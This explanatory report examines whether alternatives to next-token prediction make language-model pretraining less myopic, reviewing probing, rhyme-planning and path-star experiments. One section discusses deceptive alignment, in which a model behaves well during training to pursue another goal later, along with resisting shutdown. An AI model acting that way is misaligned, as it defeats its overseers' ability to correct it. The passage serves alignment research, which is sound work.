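# Whether multi-token, sequence-level and diffusion objectives make language-model pretraining less myopic

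## What does it mean for a training objective to be myopic?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most of its training is pretraining, in which developers fit the network to a huge collection of existing writing by having it predict each token, or small piece of text, from the ones before it. Critics call this objective, next-token prediction, myopic because it scores the model one step at a time, whereas a proof or a story depends on where the whole thing is going. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) blames it for poor long-term planning and surveys possible replacements. One alternative, training a model to predict several future tokens at once, is already used to train DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, according to *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026).

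Whether such changes make pretraining less myopic depends on what "myopic" means. An objective might push a model to look further ahead, and it might also reward the model for influencing later text. It can do either without the other.

### Tokens, losses and teacher forcing

Language models work with tokens, which are frequent strings of characters and often whole common words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of making them, byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent neighbouring pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" shortens the string to "dcddc". Applied to large amounts of web text, the method produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens.

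Given the tokens so far, the shared body of the network (the trunk) computes a long vector of numbers, and a small module on top (a head) turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training then looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next and charges the negative logarithm of it. This charge is the cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half costs about 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the total is

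$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$ and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable parameters.

The context $x_{<t}$ always comes from the real text. If a model strongly favours "dog" as the sixth word and the document has "cat", it incurs a high loss, then predicts the seventh word from a context that contains "cat" rather than its own guess. This is teacher forcing, which *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) calls the implicit standard for transformer language models. It lets the network predict every token in a document in parallel, with a mask hiding later tokens from earlier positions.

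During generation, by contrast, the model picks a token from its own probabilities, appends it to the context, and predicts again, so its earlier choices become its later input. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that arguments about short-sightedness often conflate training and generation. One well-known complaint is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86 per cent. This complaint is about generation, because it assumes that training has produced a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. A procedure that checks the output and backtracks might correct such a predictor's mistakes.

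### The summed loss already covers the whole text

Suppose a language has only four texts. "A tiger", "a lion" and "a wolf" each appear 20 per cent of the time, and "an owl" appears 40 per cent of the time. A perfect next-token predictor gives "a" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "an" 0.4. After "a" it gives each of the three animals a probability of ⅓, and after "an" it gives "owl" a probability of 1. Multiplying the probabilities along each text recovers the original frequencies, such as 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2 for "a tiger" and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "an owl".

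This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over sequences:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With the model's probabilities, the negative of that sum is the training loss above, so the summed next-token loss is the negative log-likelihood of the entire text. "Next-token" describes how this loss is broken down, with one term per token.

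What does a model that minimises this total look like? Baptista and colleagues work it out with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they agree. The mismatch between the true distribution over whole texts and the model's distribution splits into one term per position:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

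The expected training loss equals this quantity plus the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the parameters. None of the terms in this quantity can be negative, so a network flexible enough to represent the true next-token probabilities minimizes the loss by matching them everywhere. By the chain rule, it then also matches the distribution over whole texts. In the four-text language, the minimum loss is about 1.92 bits per text (0.97 for the first word and 0.95 for the second), and no model trained on another objective could have a lower expected loss.

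The perfect predictor's 0.6 for "a" is already a fact about the future. It is the summed probability of all the texts in which a tiger, lion or wolf follows. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a general version of this. They start from energy-based models, which give a single score to a complete response and so look at the whole of it by construction, and they show that every such model corresponds to exactly one next-token predictor. The predictor's score $q$ for a token $y$ after context $s$ has the form

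$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V_q(s \oplus y),$$

where $r$ is the token's immediate contribution and $V_q$ adds up the value of all possible continuations once $y$ has joined the context. At the end of a text the second term drops out. In a small test, with vocabularies and texts short enough to compute everything exactly, Blondel and colleagues trained models of both types and found that they converged to the same minimum loss.

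Now add losses on tokens further ahead. Teoh writes the standard multi-token objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}^{(k)},$$

where the $k$-th extra head predicts the token that lies $k$ places beyond the next one and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra losses. Each extra loss is smallest when its head gives the true probabilities for its own token. But the next-token probabilities already determine those. For the token after next,

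$$P(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})\, P(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t+1}).$$

With unlimited capacity, all the heads can therefore reach their optima at once. The ideal next-token prediction is then the same for every value of $\lambda$, so extra losses on future tokens cannot improve it.

If anything, the extra heads contain less information. In the four-text language, a head that predicts the second word without seeing the first gives "owl" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other animals 0.2. If we draw the two words independently from their heads, 48 per cent of the results are ungrammatical, such as "a owl" or "an tiger".

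Wyatt and colleagues write that next-token prediction favours short-term likelihood over long-range coherence, but in the toy language the greediness comes from the rule for choosing words at generation time, not from the training loss. Always taking the most likely next word starts with "a" and ends in a text with probability 0.2, missing "an owl", which has probability 0.4. Sampling from the same model produces all four texts at their proper rates.

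### Where a difference could come from

All of this assumes unlimited data, unlimited capacity and a training process that finds the minimum. Real pretraining has none of these, and multi-token and related objectives can improve next-token prediction only because it lacks them.

Capacity is the easiest to see. The term $V_q$ ranges over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens there are $10^{40}$ continuations of length ten. A network that sees only the past can compress all that into a fixed amount of computation only imperfectly. The losses at different positions and on different heads share the same trunk, so reducing one can increase another, and changing $\lambda$ changes the compromise. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives an encouraging bound on the capacity needed for good long-range prediction in recurrent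 networks, an older design that carries a running state from token to token. After optimising the next-token loss, a sufficiently large network produces continuations that no test of limited complexity can tell from real ones by examining the next $k$ tokens. The required size grows only polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on the length of the document. The theorem assumes that the network has minimised the loss, and it does not establish how close an ordinary training run comes to doing so.

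Limited data matters because many different networks fit a finite body of text about equally well. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), which studies the ideal case, notes that such studies leave out errors from finite samples, which may be worst for rare tokens, and the optimiser's tendency to favour some internal representations over others with similar losses. An added loss on later tokens brings in no new text, but it could determine which of two networks training produces when their next-token losses are nearly equal.

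The course of learning also matters, because training adjusts parameters in small steps from a random start and may settle somewhere other than the minimum. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) divides the remaining error into a part due to imperfect optimisation and a part due to what the network cannot represent. Bachmann and Nagarajan take up the optimisation part. They argue that the chain rule guarantees that a suitable next-token predictor exists, but not that teacher forcing will find it, since the visible part of the true answer can offer the model a shortcut. Blondel and colleagues present their result as a reply, placing the limitation in the difficulty of reaching the minimum rather than in the objective. Both groups accept that the optimum is fine and that training can miss it, and they differ mainly over whether to call that a fault of the objective.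 Proof alone can't settle how often training misses the optimum in practice.

### Three kinds of myopia

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, also use the word "myopic". By 2023 they had noticed that they were using it for several distinct properties, and they distinguished three.

Cognitive myopia means not computing anything about the future. A speaker with no idea which noun is coming could choose between "a" and "an" only by how common each word is in English, and would often be wrong. Next-token training penalises this kind of myopia directly, because a model that anticipates the noun predicts the article better.

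Prediction myopia means using the computation at each position only to predict the next token. Ordinary transformer training does not enforce this. Attention lets later positions use intermediate results computed at earlier ones, so training to reduce the error in a later prediction also adjusts the earlier computation. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, the next word may well be "is", which a model can predict without knowing any geography. Training can still favour retrieving "Paris" at that point for use ten words later. A model with limited capacity may even give up a little accuracy on the current token to improve a later prediction. By the argument about optima above, this trade-off disappears when capacity is unlimited.

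Consequence-blindness means having no training pressure to choose outputs for their effect on later text. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, whereas a famous banker who predicts a bank run may help cause the run. Under teacher forcing, a model's predictions are like the weather forecast because they don't change the text that follows. Suppose a rare symbol nearly always opens a long row of identical characters, which are trivial to predict. If a model put a high probability on that symbol in the middle of an ordinary sentence, its loss on the actual next token would increase, and later tokens would be no easier to predict because the real sentence would continue unchanged.

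A consequence-blind system can therefore be extremely far-sighted. Prediction myopia and consequence-blindness concern different routes by which a present computation can affect a later loss. During training, internal results reach later positions and corrections travel back along the same path, but the model's chosen word does not reach those positions. The distinction is less clear when the training text includes earlier writing by the model or by very similar models, because the text is then no longer independent of how the model behaves.

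All three definitions concern what training rewards or what a model computes. A myopic objective does not guarantee a myopic model, because training selects for good predictions and a network might produce them in ways nobody intended.

### Why alignment researchers cared

Their main worry was deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later, when its trainers can no longer correct it. This means giving up something now for a later benefit, so a system indifferent to later consequences would have no reason to do it. It would also have no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off as a means to some further end. Deception in a capable system could be very hard to detect, so some researchers proposed testing for non-myopia instead, as an earlier and more visible warning sign.

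Of the three properties, consequence-blindness matters most to this argument. Predicting that "owl" is coming in order to write "an" is lookahead, but it doesn't give a model a stake in what happens next.

Even consequence-blindness offers only partial protection. A model that faithfully predicts human writing will continue a story about a schemer by writing the schemer's next move, and that text can do harm if someone acts on it. Other researchers doubted that short-sightedness within a sentence has much to do with short-sightedness over the days or months a dangerous plan would take. One of them noted that a simple search over several candidate continuations would remove most of the short-sightedness within a sentence, and found it hard to believe that this would matter for alignment. That seems right for lookahead over a few words, but it applies less to consequence-blindness, which depends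 on whether a model's outputs feed back into its training at all, over any span.

### Two meanings of "sequence-level"

Proposals to replace next-token prediction often promise to train at the level of the sequence, and the phrase covers two quite different procedures.

"Sequence-level" can describe a loss computed over a whole fixed text. The log-likelihood of a document is sequence-level in this sense, and so is the loss for fitting an energy-based model to existing responses. Ordinary pretraining also qualifies, because by the chain rule a document's log-likelihood is the sum of its next-token log-likelihoods.

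It can also mean a score given to a text that the model wrote itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works this way. The model writes a complete response $y$, a reward function $R$ scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the second term keeps the model close to a reference model, which comes from pretraining or from later fine-tuning on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The important part is the subscript $y \sim p_\theta$: the texts under evaluation now come from the model. Baptista and colleagues give what amounts to a practical test. Pretraining never requires the model to generate a sequence, and reinforcement learning does.

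The four-text language shows this effect when a text ending in "owl" gets a reward of 1, the other texts get 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy multiplies the original probability of the "owl" text by $e$ and rescales, which raises the probability of starting with "an" from 0.40 to about 0.64. "An" becomes more likely only because it leads to "owl", and teacher forcing lacks this pressure.

A score of this second kind need not be a reward in the usual sense. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that the statistics of the completions it writes match those of real completions, without a reward function or a program that checks answers.

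The alternatives to plain next-token prediction that matter most here are these:

- Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several coming tokens from each position, usually with extra heads on a shared trunk.
- Teacherless training has a model produce a whole answer from the question alone, with the true answer hidden from its input.
- Belief-state objectives train a model to form a summary of the text so far that holds everything relevant to predicting the rest.
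- Masked diffusion language models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, and they write by filling in masks over several steps and in flexible order.
- Self-generated training makes the model's own outputs or internal states part of the input, the target or the score.

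## How far ahead do models trained only on the next token look?

Choosing between "a" and "an" in English requires a small amount of lookahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on the noun that follows. Suppose that "an" makes up a fifth of indefinite articles, and that this sentence continues with "an accountant" nine times in ten and "a bookkeeper" otherwise. A model that uses the base rate gives "an" a probability of 0.2, for an average loss of about 1.47 nats on that token. A model that predicts the likely noun gives "an" a probability of 0.9 and reduces the average loss to about 0.33. Next-token training therefore favors this lookahead because it lowers the loss on the article itself.

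Such planning reduces the loss only a little, though, because guessing the more common article is usually right, and after a wrong guess teacher forcing supplies the correct article anyway. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest this as one reason models might learn such planning late, after they have used up simpler ways of reducing the loss.

Their experiments fit that account. They gave Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". The two smallest models always answered "a". The largest produced "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and the models in between improved steadily with size. These models were instruction-tuned, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions, which had only been pretrained. The base models with 1.7 billion parameters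 or more were slightly better at "an", so pretraining is evidently enough for this much lookahead.

Next-token training doesn't produce this lookahead in every similar case. In a second task, some animals leave a group and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". The base models rarely chose "is" when one animal remained. They could do the subtraction, since they still gave the correct number after the wrong verb, but they did not use the result one word earlier to choose the verb.

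To see how the successful cases work, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, extra networks that represent part of a model's internal activity as a sparse set of features, each ideally matching one concept. In the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the article, and feed other features that promote "an". Setting such noun features to zero hurt performance on "an" examples. Multiplying them by five in examples that a model had got wrong greatly improved performance, while boosting random features did not. Hardly anything changed on "a" examples, where the default article is already correct.

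The internal direction for "accountant" seems to influence "an" mostly through an intermediate step, rather than simply because the two words have similar directions. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only the direct effect remained, the interventions became much weaker.

### Reading later tokens out of one hidden state

To find out how far ahead a model's information extends, researchers have tried to read later tokens directly from its hidden state, the vector that the trunk holds at one position and one layer. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early attempt, used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers.

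In their most successful method, they run the model on a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", copy a single hidden state from the last token, and paste it into a run on an unrelated prompt. If the second run then produces "New York City", the state must have carried some information about those words. The unrelated prompt consists of ten vectors trained to draw out as much of that information as possible.

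At the best layers, this method recovered GPT-J's own choice for the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time. A bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, did so 20.1 per cent of the time. For names that span several tokens, accuracy fell from 44 per cent for the token after next to 37 per cent for the token two places after that. Information about later tokens was most accessible in the middle layers, while information about the next token peaked at the last layer.

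The 48 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the hidden state alone predicts later tokens. The second run also received the true tokens in between, and "York" is easy to guess after "New". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are presumably easier. Their linear readouts, which used only the hidden state, scored between about 21 and 29 per cent in a middle layer for every type of token except numbers, not much better than the bigram model.

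Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input) to predict what three newer models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, would write several tokens later in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than guessing from overall token frequencies. A linear probe can miss information that a more complex method would recover, as the gap between the two methods in *Future Lens* illustrates, so the models may still encode information about tokens eight or more positions ahead.

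### Recovering the second token by marginalisation

The probabilities a model gives to the token after next can also be calculated without access to hidden states, because its next-token probabilities determine them. In this method, called marginalisation, one feeds the model each plausible next token in turn and averages its predictions for the following token, weighted by how likely each next token was. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On Multi-Token Prediction for Efficient LLM Inference*, applied it to Pythia and Llama-3 models, using only the candidates that made up the top 99 per cent of the probability.

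These second-token predictions were more accurate in larger models, and their accuracy depended heavily on the task. Translation was easier than open-ended writing because the source sentence determines much of what comes next. The initial comparison used only ten samples per task and scored twenty tokens in each.

The improvement doesn't by itself show that larger models look further ahead. The procedure runs the model again for every candidate first token, so the model can do all its work on the second token after the first is in place. Mehra and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger models spreading their probability over fewer next tokens, which leaves fewer candidates to average over. A model with no lookahead would do well on this test if it were a sharp enough next-token predictor.

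A second experiment by Mehra and colleagues tests the question more directly. They froze Pythia trunks and trained a new head on German-to-English translation to predict the second token in a single pass. They compared this head with marginalisation in a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model. The scores below show how often the correct second token was among the top five guesses.

| Pythia model | Marginalisation | New head, frozen trunk | Best result with trunk and head trained together |
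|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 68.2% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| 1 billion | 73.0% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 76.0% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 77.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |

So the head recovered a good deal of information about the second token from a trunk trained to predict the first, but clearly less than the model could work out by running again. Mehra and colleagues also found that the intermediate layers of large models settle close to the final next-token prediction well before the output. They infer that these layers have probably discarded information about later tokens. The head's score is the fairer baseline for objectives meant to make models look further ahead, since it measures what is available before the next token exists.

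### Information that a model holds but does not use

A successful probe shows that a hidden state correlates with a later token, but not that the model uses the correlation. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model does no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen also found a realistic case. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. The probe did well on Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced the models' activations at that token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and most of the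 time the models still produced the original one, so the information the probe read at that token had little effect on which animal appeared.

The strongest evidence for use over a longer distance comes from rhyme. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, describe how researchers at Anthropic traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". By default, the model ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, as one would expect if the early features were steering the line.

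That is causal evidence of planning across a whole line of verse. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was fine-tuned after pretraining, so we can't tell whether next-token prediction alone would have produced the planning.

This result also doesn't carry over to most open models. Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both represented the rhyme in advance and influenced the words before it. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

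Ma and Rui looked for the same thing across 14 models. They took pairs of first lines that differ in the final word, such as "fright" and "fear", copied the hidden state at the line break from one run into the other, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other word. In Gemma-3-27B this worked up to 63 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78. The effect was close to zero in every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size. Copying the hidden state at the first line's final word did redirect the larger models, so they seem to use that word directly when they produce the rhyme, rather than store a decision at the line break. Yet probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, and in Gemma-3 at every size. The test used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are imprecise,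 but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

Even when an early representation controls the rhyme, the words in between may not prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, and in the larger models the second line ended on the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But when they removed the final word, the rest of the altered line led to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. The clearest signs of preparation were in short stock phrases, where a feature for "night", for instance, could make the model write "in the" first. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, steering with such features produced a coherent text that set up the target word in only about 10 per cent of attempts.

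Code gives better evidence of what fine-tuning adds. Nainani and colleagues traced Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming problems that its instruction-tuned version solves, and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. In one planned case, the program has to sort pairs by their second element. When the model chose the comma after the list's name, it already had an active feature for the index "1", which appears eight tokens later and selects the second element. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Much like "an", the comma only makes sense given what follows.

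The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised problems and 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one that it failed, a formula for tetrahedral numbers, it had competing plans, with features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates planning and instruction tuning refines it. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. The gap in scores is weaker evidence because they chose problems that the tuned version had solved, so the base version could not have scored higher.

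### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving something useful behind?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two possible explanations for how a model came to have the information about later tokens that it uses. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the current token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the current token, and the same features happen to be useful at later positions.

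The "accountant" feature fits the breadcrumbs explanation well. It helps the model predict "an", and the model can then reuse it to predict the noun. A model with complete prediction myopia could do this. Decoding experiments can't separate the two explanations, since under both the hidden state contains information about future tokens.

Wu and colleagues separated pre-caching from breadcrumbs by changing how the model is trained. In their "myopic" training, later positions can still use earlier hidden states, but errors on later tokens no longer affect how the model learns to compute those states. This should remove any pre-caching but leave any breadcrumbs, so the rise in loss over ordinary training measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

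They first confirmed that transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. At each position a small model received a random number and a switch. It had to repeat the number if the switch was off, and add up a sine function of the previous ten numbers if it was on, which is too much for the small network to do well in a single step. The ordinary model learned to compute each sine as the number arrived, although the value had no use at that point. It did so even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, so about nine in ten of the stored values were never needed. The myopic models scored little better than a model that always outputs zero.

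On real text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on web passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier hidden states at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. A second network that could read the ordinary model's past states, but was trained only to predict the next token, improved the loss by just 0.02, which is little sign that the ordinary model was sacrificing the current token. For small models, breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the benefit of earlier hidden states. In the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size, and Wu and colleagues judge that pre-caching is no longer negligible at the top of that range.

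The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken more data than Wu and colleagues used, so they continued training from ordinarily pretrained checkpoints. A large model may have had more pre-caching to unlearn in the same short run, and some of the growing gap could reflect that rather than a lasting advantage. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't detect preparation for tokens further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar trend with size for articles, using a different method, but their "a" and "an" features help with the current token, so that result can't confirm that larger models do more pre-caching.

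## When does next-token training fail to teach lookahead?

Choosing between "a" and "an" takes little lookahead, and a model that guesses is usually right. But Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which one token of each answer takes several steps of lookahead and the rest take none. A mistake on that token makes the whole answer wrong. Networks trained on the puzzle with ordinary next-token prediction do no better than chance, but the same networks solve it almost perfectly when trained to write the answer backwards.

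### One hard choice and several easy ones

The puzzle is the path-star task. Several separate paths leave a central node, and the model has to write out the path that ends at a named goal. Its input is a list of the graph's edges in random order, followed by the centre and the goal. Suppose the centre is S and there are two paths, S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F. If the goal is F, the input could be

`E F | S A | B C | S D | A B | D E / S F =`

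and the correct answer is S D E F. Each edge lists the node nearer the centre first. The node names change at random from one example to the next, so a model can't just memorise that D leads to F.

The easiest way to solve it is to start from the goal. Only one edge ends in F, and it begins with E. Only one edge ends in E, and it begins with D, which is connected to S. The first step is therefore D, not A. Once D is written, each remaining step can be read off a single edge.

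Under teacher forcing, D is already in the input when the model has to predict E, so the model can find the edge that begins with D and copy its second node. It can then do the same with E to get F. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The cheat works for every node except D, because two edges begin with S.

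A model that copies edges and guesses the first step has a loss of about 0.69 on D, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss, and almost zero on E and F. Because the model learns from its errors, E and F now contribute almost nothing to training, though it could have learned the backward search from them. If it had to predict E without seeing D, it would need to look up the node before F, which is the first step in the search back to D. When it can see D, the loss doesn't encourage it to learn that step.

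### The search argument

The model still receives a training signal from D in every example. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this signal is too weak to learn from. Suppose a network could learn any of ten simple operations at each step of its computation, such as "find this node in the list and take the node before it". In a path of five nodes, getting from the goal back to the first node after the centre takes three steps, so there are 1,000 possible chains of operations. In a path of twenty nodes there are $10^{18}$. A single wrong operation sends the search to an unrelated node, so a chain with two correct steps out of three predicts the first node no better than a chain with none. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here a partly correct solution brings no improvement at all. With a set $C$ of candidate operations and a chain of $\ell$ steps, the learner has to search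 on the order of

$$|C|^{\ell}$$

possibilities.

Bachmann and Nagarajan list several assumptions behind this argument. It fails if pretraining has already taught the model to solve similar problems step by step, or if the path is so short that a single lookup reaches the first node. It also fails if the training set covers every possible arrangement of the edges, since the model could then memorise the answer's position in the list. It fails, too, if the network is biased towards repeating the same operation at every step, since that leaves only $|C|$ options to search.

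That last exception is a problem for the argument, because the path-star task repeats one operation. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so its design doesn't incline it to repeat an operation, but the task still isn't the worst case that the formula describes. The argument also has trouble explaining failures on short paths. Models fail even when only three backward steps are needed, and with ten candidate operations per step that makes a thousand combinations, which is few by the standards of neural-network training. The real set of candidate operations may be far larger than ten, but the argument doesn't include an estimate of it. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that their case is empirical and conceptual and that they have no formal proof.

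### What the models learned

They trained three networks on 200,000 examples of each graph shape, drawing the node names from 100 values. GPT-Mini was a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 large was a pretrained transformer with 36 layers, and Mamba was a recurrent network without attention. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so failures can't be due to unfamiliar graph sizes. They trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data to rule out late improvement.

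All three networks fitted the training data but performed at chance on new graphs. The exception was the largest graph, where some networks could not fit the training data. Accuracy was between 48.5 and 49.8 per cent with two paths of five nodes, about 20 per cent with five paths, and between 8 and 10 per cent with ten paths. Attention is not the cause, because Mamba, which does not use attention, failed in the same way.

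GPT-2 large's results depended heavily on the training format. Each figure is the percentage of complete paths the model got right.

| Graph (nodes per path include the centre) | Chance | Next-token training | Answer reversed | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
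| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

In the reversed format, the model writes F E D S. Each step is now a single lookup with one possible result, so copying edges works for the whole path. The loss and the network are unchanged, so neither of them rules out a solution.

Several other tests support this account. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, the models followed that path to its end more than 95 per cent of the time on all but the largest graph, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the correct first step, GPT-Mini completed even paths of 40 nodes almost without error, so accumulating mistakes are not the problem. GPT-2 large still scored at chance when trained on the first step alone, with the rest of the answer removed. It got 50.2 per cent for two paths of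 five nodes and 18.9 per cent for five paths. The first step is therefore hard to learn on its own, and the cheat removes the training signal from later steps that could have helped. The cheat doesn't seem to interfere directly with learning the first step.

Memorisation was possible in principle on the smallest graph, because its eight edges can appear in 40,320 orders and 200,000 examples would include nearly all of them several times. The networks didn't find a general version of that solution either.

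### Hiding the answer during training

If the visible answer causes the trouble, one remedy is to hide it. In teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the true answer in the model's input, while the true answer remains the target. For a question $q$ and an answer $r_1,\dots,r_L$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacherless}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\big(r_i \mid q, \underbrace{\ast,\dots,\ast}_{i-1}\big),$$

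where each $\ast$ is the same uninformative token. The ordinary loss has the true tokens $r_{<i}$ in those places. At test time the model again gets only the question and the dummy tokens, so it has to work out every token of the answer without reading any of the others.

In the small example, the model can copy F from the question, find E with one lookup and find D with two, which suggests that it should learn the end of the path first. Bachmann and Nagarajan observed that order when they tracked GPT-2 large on five paths of five nodes. Accuracy increased first for the node just before the goal, then for the one before it, and last for the first step. Each node gives the network a starting point for the next one back, so an all-or-nothing problem becomes a series of small steps. The trained model must then work out the whole path internally before it produces the first node, which takes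 substantial lookahead.

The method works only within narrow limits. GPT-2 large also solved two paths of ten nodes, with 98.8 per cent accuracy, but it failed completely on two paths of twenty and on twenty paths of five. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none. Many of these scores are zero rather than chance level because the networks could not even fit the training data. Without the cheat, a network that doesn't find the backward search has no easier way to lower its loss on the middle of the path.

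Teacherless training also suits this puzzle particularly well because each question has exactly one correct answer. When several answers are possible, predicting each token without seeing the others can produce mismatched combinations like "a owl".

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested three-digit addition, where the first digit of a sum can depend on carries from the digits after it. GPT-Mini needed fewer training steps with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and slightly fewer still when it wrote the sum backwards. It did learn to add with ordinary training, so here the shortcut seems to slow learning rather than prevent it.

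### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, using smaller transformers and two million examples per graph shape. No model learned the task in 11 runs for each of four shapes. When the answer was reversed, the models again learned the task every time.

Frydenlund then changed how the graph appears in the input. When only the order of the paths was random and each path's edges stayed together, a model that read the question before the graph succeeded in every run. This doesn't prove much, because the first node was always a fixed number of positions before the goal, so the model could find it by counting. Moving the question to the front while keeping the edges shuffled didn't help.

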